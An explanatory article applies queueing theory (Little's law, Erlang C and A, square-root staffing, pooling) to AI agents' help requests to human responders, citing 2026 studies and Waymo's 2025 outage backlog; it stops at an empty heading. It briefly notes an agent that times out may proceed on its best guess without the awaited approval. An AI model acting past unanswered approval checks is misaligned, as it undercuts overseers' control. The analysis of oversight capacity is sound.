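# How AI agents' help requests are queued, ranked and routed to human responders

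## Why agents' requests for help form queues

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps on a person's behalf, for example by reading files, running commands, writing code or filling in orders. An agent cannot or is not allowed to take some steps alone, because it lacks a fact, the person who delegated the task left a preference unstated, or the organisation's rules reserve the decision for a human. It then sends a help request, which here means any question, approval or decision that takes up some of a person's time. One person may have several agents at work, and a large organisation may have thousands, so their requests compete for people's time and wait in a queue. This raises the practical questions of how long the queue will get, how many people must staff it, which request they should take first and who is able to answer it.

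A queue can form with as few as two agents and one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. One agent is building a daily sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. Another is writing a checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused until the same person answers. The questions are easy, but if each takes two minutes to read and answer, one agent waits two minutes and the other waits four. If the person is in a meeting when the questions arrive, both agents also wait for the rest of the meeting.

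### Requests, responders and what an agent does meanwhile

Responders are the people who answer help requests, and a pool is a group of responders who draw from one queue. The owner of the two Codex agents is a pool of one. The queue discipline is the rule that determines which waiting request a responder takes next. The familiar rule is first come, first served, but a responder could instead take the most urgent request, the shortest or the most recent.

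An agent with a question outstanding has more choices than a person standing in line. It can stop, as the two Codex agents did. It can get on with the parts of the task that do not depend on the answer. Or it can keep looking for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that handles a purchase for a manager and does not know the longest acceptable delivery time. While the question waits, the agent can extract suppliers' prices and compute the full cost of each offer, or it can go through earlier orders in which the manager may have stated the limit. If it finds the limit there, it withdraws the question, and the manager never has to answer it. (Whether such an agent should have asked in the first place is a separate problem, which Wang and colleagues treat with a mathematical model.)

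Waiting for help delays a task only if the agent runs out of other work on it. If an agent has 40 minutes of other work and the answer comes after 24, the task finishes no later than it would with an instant reply. If the agent has nothing else to do, the wait delays the task by the full 24 minutes.

### Load, utilization and Little's law

Queueing theory began in 1909, when Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Exchange, published its first paper. The unit of load, the erlang, is named after him. Two quantities describe most of what matters about a queue. The arrival rate is the average number of requests that arrive per unit of time. The service time is how long a responder spends on one request, not counting the time the request waited.

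A responder who receives 8 requests an hour and needs an average of 6 minutes for each has 48 minutes of work every hour. The offered load is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean service time, here 0.8 erlangs, or enough work to keep 0.8 of a responder busy. Utilization is the offered load divided by the number of responders, which gives the share of their time that requests fill. It is 80% with one responder and would fall to 40% if two shared the same load.

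Under Little's law, the average number of requests in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request waits. The law follows from adding up the waiting time per hour in two ways. Counted by request, the total is the number of arrivals per hour times the mean wait. Counted by the clock, it is one hour times the average number of requests waiting. Over time, the two totals must match. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order in which requests are answered, provided the queue does not grow without end. A manager who sees 12 requests waiting on average, with 8 arriving each hour, can therefore calculate a mean wait of an hour and a half without timing any requests.

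### How long a request waits for one responder

Requests for help can queue even when responders have spare time, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and take different amounts of time to handle. A responder with 80% utilization has an average of 12 free minutes per hour. If a request came exactly every 7.5 minutes and took exactly 6, none would wait. But when three requests arrive together, or one takes 20 minutes, a queue can form, and the responder can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for the next rush.

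The standard model, which queueing theorists write M/M/1, puts this irregularity in its simplest form. Requests arrive at random, each independently of the others. Service times follow an exponential distribution: many are short, a few are long, and the time a responder has already spent on a request gives no clue to how much remains. Under these conditions the mean wait is

utilization / (1 − utilization) × mean service time.

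The formula follows from Little's law. Let S be the mean service time, ρ the utilization and T the mean time from asking to having the answer, service included. Each request ahead of a new one will take S more on average, even the one in progress, because service times are exponentially distributed. Since arrivals are random, the average number of requests ahead of a new one equals the overall average number in the system, which by Little's law is the arrival rate times T. So T equals S for the request itself, plus arrival rate × T × S for those ahead. The arrival rate times S is ρ, which gives T = S + ρT, and hence T = S / (1 − ρ). Subtracting S leaves the wait, ρS / (1 − ρ).

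For the responder with 8 requests an hour, the wait is 0.8 / 0.2 × 6 = 24 minutes, four times the service time. By Little's law, an average of 3.2 requests are waiting. In the table, the service time stays at 6 minutes and only the number of requests changes.

| Requests per hour | Utilization | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 3.2 |
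| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 8.1 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 18 |

Going from 8 requests an hour to 9 adds half an hour to the average wait, and going from 9 to 9.5 adds another hour. At 10 an hour the responder has no spare time, and in the model the queue grows without limit. If agents put their questions so clearly that an answer takes 3 minutes instead of 6, utilization at 8 requests an hour drops to 40% and the average wait falls from 24 minutes to 2.

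Waits also vary widely around the 24-minute average. Under first come, first served, one request in five has no wait because the responder is free, while about one in nine waits more than an hour.

Real help requests fit the exponential assumption only roughly, and the mean wait is sensitive to it. In 1930 Felix Pollaczek solved the case of one responder with any distribution of service times. If every answer took exactly 6 minutes, the mean wait at 80% utilization would be 12 minutes, half the 24 minutes above. If instead nine requests in ten were approvals that took 1 minute and the tenth were a review that took 51 minutes, the mean service time and utilization would be unchanged, but the mean wait would rise to 87 minutes because many approvals would arrive during each review. Agents plausibly send a similar mixture of one-click approvals and long reviews, so the 24-minute estimate may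 well be too low.

These figures also overstate waits for a responder who starts each morning with an empty queue, because they are long-run averages. The overstatement is especially large at 95%, where the queue needs far more than a working day to reach its average length.

### People with several agents in 2026

How often one person faces competing requests depends partly on how many agents they run at once. The best count comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analysed usage records from Codex. It measured each user's peak number of simultaneous agents in the week before 11 June 2026, counting two agents as simultaneous if their work overlapped by more than 30 seconds. In that week, 63.9% of people with personal accounts and 67.4% of those with employer-provided accounts never ran two agents at once, and most of the rest peaked at two. Inside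 OpenAI, only 10.7% of workers kept to a single agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The heaviest 1% of OpenAI's users ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, or roughly three agents around the clock.

These figures are peaks, so a single busy quarter of an hour puts a person in the top group for the week. Johnston and colleagues did not count agents' questions or measure how long agents waited for answers. Most of them work for OpenAI, which makes the product, and they describe its staff as unrepresentative of organisations today, with unlimited use and colleagues who know the tools well. The figures do show that in mid-2026 most users of the product had little or no queue, while a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff could have had one every day.

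*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October 2026 that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes an employee who described the experience that way.

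According to Anthropic, agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive Claude sessions waiting for human input. This differs from the responder's 80% utilization in the example, which is the share of time that the person is busy. Agents' idle time alone doesn't show whether people were overloaded or attending to other things, because both situations can produce the same share. If ten agents each run for 12 minutes and then need 6 minutes of one person's time, that person is always busy. Each agent gets one answer an hour, so it works for 12 minutes and is idle for 48, or 80% of the time. A single agent that runs for 12 minutes and whose owner checks on it once an hour is also idle 80% of the time, but answering it takes little of the owner's time.

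In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) raises a related doubt, noting that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little in itself. The important cost is the delay cost, the harm or loss that each further hour of waiting causes, and it depends on the task behind the question.

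Other findings point more clearly to pressure on the people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein reports that it was 29% in the infrastructure group. One of the tools employees built is an agent that triages other agents' requests. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long a person would need just to read a week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. The estimate was 12 hours for marketing staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody reads all of it, so the estimate is an upper limit on service time. The number of requests a responder can handle will depend largely on how much of the output they choose to read before answering.

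All this comes from one company, Anthropic, which uses its own product unusually heavily. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the study rests on internal data and 17 interviews at the company, which tripled in size within a year, and cautions that much of the rest of the economy could not copy what Anthropic does.

Better agents will not necessarily shorten the queue. In a 2025 study, Anthropic found that the number of actions its coding agent, Claude Code, took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 over six months. That halves the number of requests for a given amount of work. But the rate at which requests arrive is the number of agents multiplied by how often each one asks. If a person then runs twice as many agents, or each agent acts twice as fast, requests arrive as quickly as before.

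### What agents share with callers and patients

Researchers worked on most of these problems long before there were AI agents. Call centre managers needed to know how many people to put on the phones and who should take which call. Emergency departments had to decide whom to treat first when patients arrived faster than doctors could see them. Crowdsourcing platforms, which hand small tasks to many online workers, had to work out which workers give reliable answers to which questions. Much of this work, though not all, applies to agents, because load and waiting times are calculated the same way whether people or agents are in the queue.

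When the wait on a telephone line gets long, some callers hang up, which limits the length of the queue but loses calls. Agents don't get impatient, so their requests stay in the queue unless their designers set a time limit or the agents find the answer themselves. Unlike a patient, who may get worse while waiting, a paused coding task usually stays as the agent left it. The exceptions are tasks that affect the outside world, such as when a payment has already gone out or a fault is still spreading.

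Callers are also numerous and independent of one another, so random arrivals at a steady rate describe them fairly well. One person has only a few agents, and an agent that has stopped to wait sends no further requests. With five such agents, a new request can never have more than four ahead of it, so if each answer takes 6 minutes, the mean wait cannot exceed 24 minutes however often the agents ask. Congestion then leaves agents idle instead of producing a long line. Agents' requests can also be linked. If a password expires, every agent that uses it may ask for the new one within the same minute, and the M/M/1 formula does not allow for such bursts.

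Whoever runs AI agents can change when they ask for help, unlike a hospital, which has no control over when people fall ill. Wang and colleagues mention that when OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, is short of staff, it can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to a human.

Agents also describe the urgency of their own requests, whereas in an emergency department a trained nurse examines the patient and judges how urgent the case is. Hochstein reports that one engineer at Anthropic found the agents' descriptions close to useless, and compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

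## How many responders a given load needs

A pool needs more responders than its offered load in erlangs, or its queue grows without limit. If agents send 80 requests an hour and each takes 6 minutes to answer, the load is 8 erlangs, so the pool needs at least nine responders. How many more it should have depends on how long the requests can wait.

The load rises and falls with the agents' output. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams of people and AI agents. In each work period, the simulated agents raise a random number of requests, with an average proportional to the number of work items they completed. The average also rises as technical debt builds up in the code. Unhandled requests carry over into the next period. These are unmeasured modelling assumptions, but making requests proportional to completed work is a sensible default for planning.

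### The chance of having to wait

The standard model for a pool extends M/M/1 to c responders. It keeps the random arrivals and exponential service times, and responders answer requests first come, first served. If λ requests arrive per hour and the mean service time is S hours, a busy responder finishes μ = 1/S requests per hour, the offered load is R = λS, and the utilization is ρ = R/c. Call centres call the formula for the probability of having to wait Erlang C.

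Its derivation follows the number of requests in the system, whether waiting or in progress. An arrival moves this number up by one, which happens λ times an hour. A completed answer moves it down by one. With k requests present, that happens kμ times an hour if everyone who has asked is getting an answer (k no greater than c), and cμ times an hour if all c responders are busy. Over a long period the system must move from k − 1 up to k as often as it moves back down. If p(k) is the share of time with k requests present, then

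λ × p(k − 1) = kμ × p(k) for k up to c, and λ × p(k − 1) = cμ × p(k) beyond.

So p(1) is R times p(0), p(2) is R²/2 times p(0), and p(k) is R^k/k! times p(0), up to k = c. Beyond c, each state is ρ times as common as the one before it, and the series 1 + ρ + ρ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − ρ). Adding the states in which someone is free, and separately those in which everyone is busy, gives two weights:

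F = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = R^c/c! × 1/(1 − ρ)

P(wait) = B / (F + B)

P(wait) is the share of time when every responder is busy. It is also the share of requests that have to wait, because a request arriving at random is equally likely to come at any moment. With one responder, F is 1 and B is ρ/(1 − ρ), so P(wait) equals ρ, the utilization.

For ten responders and a load of 8, F is 2,136 and B is 296/0.2, or 1,479. The probability of waiting is 1,479/3,616, or 41%.

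### The mean wait and the long waits

When everyone is busy, the number of requests waiting is n with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^n, which averages ρ/(1 − ρ). Multiplying by P(wait) gives the average queue over all hours, and Little's law turns that into a mean wait by dividing by λ:

mean wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ) = P(wait) × S / (c − R).

The second form is easier to remember. A request that has to wait waits, on average, one service time divided by the number of spare responders. Ten responders with a load of 8 have two to spare, so requests that have to wait do so for 3 minutes on average. The mean wait across all requests, including the 59% that do not wait, is 1.2 minutes.

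The same reasoning gives the share of long waits. While everyone is busy, the pool finishes cμ requests an hour. Each time it finishes one, there is a chance of 1 − ρ that a given waiting request is next, however long it has already waited. Its turn therefore comes at a constant rate of cμ(1 − ρ), which equals cμ − λ, and a constant rate means an exponential distribution:

P(wait longer than t) = P(wait) × exp(−(cμ − λ)t).

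In the example, cμ − λ is 100 − 80 = 20 an hour, or one every 3 minutes. The share of requests that wait more than 5 minutes is 0.409 × exp(−5/3), which is 7.7%. So although the mean wait is 1.2 minutes, about 50 of the 640 requests in an eight-hour day wait more than 5 minutes, and about 9 wait more than 10. If every agent has 5 minutes of other work to do, only those 50 requests hold up a task.

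| Responders | Utilization | Share that wait | Mean wait | Share that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89% | 65% | 3.9 minutes | 28% |
| 10 | 80% | 41% | 1.2 minutes | 7.7% |
| 11 | 73% | 24% | 0.5 minutes | 2.0% |
| 12 | 67% | 14% | 0.2 minutes | 0.5% |

Call centres often set a target for the share of callers who wait longer than a given time. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002), in *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, describe an industry standard under which at least 80% of callers wait no more than 20 seconds, and say they know of no reasoned justification for either number. In the example, ten responders answer 63% of requests within 20 seconds, eleven answer 79% and twelve answer 89%, so the standard would require twelve. A 20-second limit makes some sense for a person holding a telephone, but for an agent, a better guide is how long it can keep working without the answer.

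Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, show average waits and utilization for each of the 3,867 hours that one fairly small call centre was open in 1999. Individual hours vary widely, but the averages follow the curve the Erlang C formula predicts. Researchers have also begun to apply the formula to people who check the work of AI. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) uses it for doctors who confirm AI-assisted consultations. The chance of a delay rises sharply as utilization nears 100% whether there are 6, 10 or 15 doctors, though larger groups have shorter delays at any given utilization.

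### Square-root staffing

Erlang C has to be recalculated for every load, and it gives little feel for how staffing should grow. A simpler rule comes from imagining a pool with unlimited responders, where no request ever waits. The number of people busy at any moment would then average R and vary around it with a standard deviation of √R. For a load of 100, about 100 people would be busy, give or take 10. A real pool should therefore have R people for the average load, plus a margin in proportion to √R for the fluctuations:

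c = R + β√R

The number β sets the service level, and a larger β means fewer waits. According to Gans and colleagues, Erlang described this relationship in 1924 and reported that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used such rules since 1913.

The imaginary pool understates waiting, because a real queue keeps responders busy after the rush that caused it has ended. For β = 1 it puts the chance of waiting at 16%. Halfin and Whitt worked out the true value for large pools in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (1981). Mathematicians had until then studied two extremes. If the number of responders stays fixed while utilization rises towards 100%, almost every request waits in the limit. If utilization stays fixed while the pool grows, almost none does. Halfin and Whitt let both grow together and held the chance of waiting constant. As van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and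 Zwart (2017) explain in *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems*, the chance of waiting settles strictly between 0 and 1 only if the margin grows with the square root of the load, and then

P(wait) → 1 / (1 + β × Φ(β)/φ(β)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at β and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of β. For β = 1 these are 0.242 and 0.841, so the limit is 1/4.48, or 22%. The table sets β to 1 and works out the exact Erlang C values for 6-minute requests.

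| Offered load | Spare responders | Total responders | Utilization | Share that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 30 | 83% | 25% | 18 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 9 seconds |
| 400 | 20 | 420 | 95% | 23% | 4 seconds |

The load in the last row is 16 times that in the first, but the margin is only four times as large. Merging teams helps because the margin grows more slowly than the load.

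A fixed workload per person is therefore a poor staffing rule across pools of different sizes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations define a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer. If every pool ran at a cap of 80% utilization, 41% of requests would wait in a pool of 10 and 2% in a pool of 100. The cap is still useful because tired or hurried reviewers miss errors however short the queue is, but it doesn't determine how long requests wait. The same guidance also recommends tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch.

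The right β depends on what waiting costs compared with what responders cost. Let r be the delay cost of one request for an hour, divided by the cost of employing one responder for an hour. Gans and colleagues give a formula, from work by Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman, for the β that minimises the two costs together. For r up to about 10 it is

β = √( r / (1 + r(√(π/2) − 1)) ).

If an hour of waiting costs ten times as much as an hour of a responder's time, β is 1.68 and a load of 25 needs about 33 people. If the costs are equal, β is 0.89 and the load needs about 29. If waiting costs only a tenth as much, which may be realistic when the only loss is an idle agent, β is 0.31 and 27 people are enough. So an organisation that can only guess its delay cost to within a factor of ten will still get its staffing roughly right. The formula assumes that every waiting request costs the same, so it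 doesn't suit a queue where one request in a hundred concerns a payment about to leave the account.

### When a waiting request gives up

Erlang C assumes that every caller waits until someone answers. In Erlang A (the A stands for abandonment), each waiting caller hangs up after a random time, called the caller's patience. In the derivation above, when all c responders are busy and n callers are waiting, the number in the system now falls at a rate of cμ plus n times the rate at which each waiting caller hangs up. Callers leave faster as the queue gets longer, so it can't grow without limit even if the load exceeds what the staff can handle.

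Even a little abandonment can greatly change how many responders are needed. Gans and colleagues fitted Erlang A to a busy half-hour at a Charlotte call centre with 223 staff on the phones, and estimated that callers were willing to wait 30 minutes on average. For the same half-hour, Erlang C implied that staff were busy more than 100% of the time. With two more people, it gave a stable queue but a mean wait of nearly seven minutes, about ten times too long. Gans and colleagues recommend Erlang A as the standard, and note that managers often complain of software that leads them to overstaff.

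An agent can give up on a question in at least three ways, which affect the pool of responders differently. It may find the answer itself and withdraw the question, which saves the responder's time without harming the task. It may reach a time limit and drop the action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires the system to refuse an action by default if the wait for human approval exceeds its limit. Or the agent may go ahead on its best guess.

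Suppose requests in the ten-person pool expire after 6 minutes on average, the same as the time it takes to answer one. Waiting requests then leave at the same rate as requests in progress, so the number present behaves as in the imaginary pool with unlimited responders. The share of requests that have to wait falls from 41% to 28%, and the mean wait from 1.2 minutes to 19 seconds, but 5.3% of requests never get an answer. If agents give up immediately whenever nobody is free, 12% go unanswered. Erlang B, an older formula for telephone lines that give a busy signal, describes this second case. In both cases, a manager who looks only at waiting times would see a great improvement and miss the unanswered requests.

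The improvement disappears if the agent resubmits its expired requests. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) studied the telephone lines on which Missouri interviews applicants for food assistance. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Since applicants cannot get the benefit without the interview, most had reason to call back, and their calls made the queue longer for everyone. Daw and colleagues fitted a model with redialling to data from court documents and concluded that Erlang A, which treats abandoned calls as gone for good, underestimates the staff needed. If an agent resubmits every expired request, those requests also return to the queue, and the responders eventually have to do all 8 erlangs of work.

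### When some answers take much longer than others

Responders may also have to repair an agent's wrong guess, which can take far longer than answering its question would have. For a single responder, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the exact effect of this variation in handling time on the mean wait.

A newly arrived request waits for the requests ahead of it in the queue and for the rest of the one in progress. If W is the mean wait, Little's law puts λW requests in the queue, and they take λW × S, or ρW, to answer. A request is in progress with probability ρ. How much of it is left depends on the spread. Long answers take up more of the clock than short ones, so a newcomer is more likely to arrive during a long one, and the average time remaining is the mean of the squared service times divided by 2S. Adding these up gives W = ρW + ρ × (mean square)/(2S), and therefore

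W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × S.

Here v is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every answer takes the same time and 1 for the exponential distribution, which gives the M/M/1 formula. With nine one-minute approvals for every 51-minute review, v is 6.25, so the wait is 3.6 times as long as with exponential service times, or 87 minutes instead of 24.

No such exact formula exists for several responders, but a common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by the same factor, (1 + v)/2. With the mixture, the mean wait in the ten-person pool would rise from 1.2 minutes to about 4.5. Gans and colleagues caution that the approximation can be inaccurate for large pools with high utilization, so this is only a rough estimate.

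### AI assistance that saves time and lengthens the queue

Variation in task time matters particularly where AI does the first draft and a person checks it. Most checks are quick, but an error that slips through can take hours to fix. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula to this case, treating the human team as a single responder. In their worked example, a task done by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation (v = 0.10). With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and in 15% of cases an error escapes and causes rework averaging about 2 hours 20 minutes. The mean human time per task drops to 51 minutes, but v rises to 1.25.

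When one task arrives every two hours, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo call this combination of faster tasks and slower queues the variance wedge. It shrinks as the team gets busier, because near full capacity even a small cut in mean task time greatly increases the little spare capacity left. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. At 0.9 an hour, tasks wait almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI.

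These waits end when someone starts on the task, and AI compares better if the time spent on the task is also counted. In the same example, the total time from arrival to completion is longer with AI only at loads between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and never by more than about 75 seconds. The variance wedge therefore matters little here if the concern is when the work is finished. It would matter more for short, urgent questions stuck behind someone else's rework.

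For a team that already has more work than it can do, AI may still be the only way to get a stable queue. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the team in the example can keep up only if at least 61% of tasks go through AI. Above 1.18 an hour, it can't keep up even if all of them do. The load depends on total human time, so a tool that drafts in seconds doesn't reduce it if checking and repairs take longer than doing the task by hand.

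Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them in any organisation. Their model also assumes that all tasks are alike and that one team does both the reviewing and the repairs. To apply it to help requests, an organisation would have to record repair time against the request that caused it. It would need to collect these records for a long time, because v depends mostly on rare, very long repairs. Until then, a dashboard that shows only approvals per hour would make the AI route look like a pure gain.

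## One shared pool or several separate teams

Ten responders can share one queue or each keep their own. With the earlier load of 80 six-minute requests an hour, split evenly, responders are busy 80% of the time either way, but the mean wait is 24 minutes with separate queues and 1.2 minutes with a shared one.

The difference arises because, with separate queues, a responder can sit idle while a request waits for somebody else. Each responder is free 20% of the time and has at least one request waiting 64% of the time. If the queues are independent, then 89% of the time at least one of the ten responders is idle while a request waits in another queue. A shared queue prevents this because a free responder takes the next request, whoever sent it. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give the same explanation for the gain. By Little's law, an average of 32 requests are waiting across the ten separate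 queues, compared with 1.6 in the shared one.

### How large a pool needs to be

Most of the gain comes from the first few mergers. In the table, utilization stays at 80% and each answer takes 6 minutes on average.

| Arrangement | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| Ten responders with separate queues | 24 minutes |
| Five teams of two | 10.7 minutes |
| Two teams of five | 3.3 minutes |
| One pool of ten | 1.2 minutes |
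| One pool of twenty, with twice the requests | 0.4 minutes |

Pairing up responders saves 13 minutes per request, while merging two pools of ten saves less than one minute. In a pool of ten, somebody is free 59% of the time, so merging can only help with requests that arrive during the other 41%. Merging helps more when teams are busier. At 95% utilization, merging ten separate queues cuts the mean wait from 114 minutes to about 10.

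Organisations can also get much of the benefit without a full merger. *Queuing with future information* (2012) describes a model in which separate stations hold most of the capacity and share the small remainder. Without shared capacity, the average queue grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ) as utilization ρ nears 100%. With even a little, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − ρ). The proof covers very large systems, so it gives no exact figure for ten people, but it suggests keeping one or two responders who help wherever the queue is longest. *Optimal Partition for Multi-Type Queueing System* (2021) also cites a 2020 result that a suitable routing policy reduces idle time in separate queues. For example, if each new request goes to the shortest queue, it never joins a busy responder's line while another responder is free.

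These calculations take the arrival rate as given. In simulations by *Chasing Tails* (2026), customers instead see the queue and choose whether to join it. The shared queue gave the better overall result in every scenario with a load up to 100% of capacity. Pooling did not make up for the shortage of capacity at loads of 105% and above, where separate queues did better in 13 of 18 scenarios, because too many customers joined the shared queue despite its length. In one case with a load of 110%, customers who joined the shared queue found an average of 26.4 people in it, compared with 3.4 in a separate one.

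### Short requests behind long ones

A shared queue can also make quick requests wait behind slow ones. *Optimal Partition for Multi-Type Queueing System* explains that separating the fast customers leaves more capacity unused, but that the gain can outweigh this loss if service times vary greatly.

For the earlier mixture of nine one-minute approvals to every 51-minute review, the approximate mean wait in the ten-person pool was 4.5 minutes. If two people take only the approvals (a load of 1.2 erlangs) and the other eight take only the reviews (6.8 erlangs), the same approximation gives mean waits of about 17 seconds for approvals and 12 minutes for reviews. The average across all requests is then 1.5 minutes, so the split has the shorter average wait unless the single-pool estimate is at least three times too high.

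The split has to match the work closely. If one more person moves from reviews to approvals, the seven left on reviews are busy 97% of the time, and reviews wait nearly two hours. A fixed split that suits one day's mix of requests could fail the next, whereas a single pool adjusts automatically.

### When nobody owns the queue

People may also work more slowly when they share a queue. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied an emergency department in northern California that changed its system in August 2008. Before the change, patients waited in a common queue, and a nurse assigned each one to a physician only when a bed became free. Afterwards, the nurse assigned the physician right after assessing the patient. Each physician now had six beds, two hallway gurneys and two nurses, and could see on a screen which waiting patients were theirs. Under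 both systems, the nurse assigned physicians in strict rotation.

The analysis covered 231,081 patients between March 2007 and July 2010. A separate area for minor cases kept its old procedure throughout, so Song and colleagues could compare it with the main department and remove the effect of anything that influenced both equally. The 2015 journal version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* estimated that the average stay fell by 17% and the average wait by 9% under separate queues. For a patient of medium severity, the stay was 39 minutes shorter and the wait 4 minutes shorter. The 2013 draft had estimated a 10% fall in the stay, or 32 minutes, so the size of the effect depends on the details of the analysis.

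Song and colleagues attribute the result to ownership. Physicians with their own patients and beds had a reason to hurry tests along and free up beds. They could no longer slow down near the end of a shift and leave patients in the waiting room for a colleague. The 2013 draft found no significant change in how often they ordered X-rays or admitted patients to the hospital, which makes it less likely that they saved time by providing less care.

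The old system was a poor example of a pool, though. Its strict rotation kept a free physician from taking the next patient out of turn, so the department lost much of the benefit of pooling. The change also gave physicians their own beds, nurses and list of patients at the same time, and the study cannot separate these effects. Ownership probably matters less for help requests than for patients, because a patient in the main department stayed about four hours on average, which gave a physician far more time to save than a one-minute approval does.

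Responders can also turn a shared queue into private ones. In many emergency departments, physicians claim patients from a common list, and some claim several at once. A colleague who is free then cannot take the patients a busy physician has claimed. Hathaway, Kagan and Jones (2026), in *One at a Time?*, examined 1.4 million visits to five departments. Patients claimed in a batch stayed about 9% to 12% longer than patients the same physician claimed one at a time under similar conditions. Unrecorded differences between the patients could explain some of this association.

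Hathaway and colleagues also proved, in a queueing model, that a group has its highest throughput when each member takes one patient at a time. They then tested whether people would do this when it paid them the most. In an online experiment, 94% of healthcare workers still claimed batches, as did 73% of emergency physicians in a second experiment. Many of the physicians said they wanted to stay busy. Adding one sentence that said batching could leave a partner idle reduced the share who batched by 17 percentage points in both groups. Hathaway and colleagues recommend changing the screen on which physicians claim patients rather than relying on pay. For help requests, the equivalent would be software that releases one request at a time to each responder.

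### What a stranger has to read first

The person who gave an agent its task already knows why the work matters and what they have decided before. Another responder has to read the history first, so each answer takes longer. The table gives the shared queue's mean wait at different answering times, for the ten responders with 8 requests an hour each. For comparison, the wait is 24 minutes when owners answer their own agents and take 6 minutes per request.

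| Minutes a stranger needs per answer | Mean wait in the shared queue |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 minutes |
| 7.2 | 15 minutes |
| 7.3 | 25 minutes |
| 7.5 or more | Grows without limit |

At this utilization, pooling no longer helps once strangers need about a fifth more time than owners. A stranger may need no extra time to approve a routine command, but could easily take twice as long to settle a question about a half-finished design. One compromise is to send each request to its owner first and, if the owner doesn't respond within a set time, to the pool with a summary of the task.

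### When many agents get stuck at once

Pooling averages out fluctuations in demand across teams, so it helps less when every team is busy at the same time. Erlang's formulas don't account for such bursts, but agents with the same model, instructions and tools can all hit the same obstacle within minutes of each other.

The best-documented case is a power failure on 20 December 2025 that put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote responder to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog that delayed responses. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests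 began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its ride service 55 minutes later. Over the 11 hours, the cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help, though not all of these stops involved dark signals.

According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, and it told city officials that the system had been overwhelmed. CBS News also reports that cars lost contact with their base when the cellular network failed, so a shortage of responders may not explain every stop. Waymo's public accounts do not include the requests per minute or response times needed to measure the burst of requests.

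There is even less evidence for software agents. Carter (2026) asserts in *Shared Queues Are Exposing Weaknesses in Human and AI Workforce Management* that customer-service AI passes cases to humans in clusters, but gives no measurements. Nobody appears to have published timestamps of deployed software agents' help requests that could confirm or refute this.

A staffing estimate that is adequate when requests arrive independently can be far too low when many arrive at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every car drove itself. The calculation assumes that each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. If an emergency caused 147,000 cars to need help at once, then even with every operator on duty, each would have seven or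 eight cars to help, and the last cars would wait about 35 minutes.

Linked requests may also need answers in a particular order. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing particular cars first. A responder who treats each request as independent would not know which cars to free first.

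### Staffing for uneven arrivals

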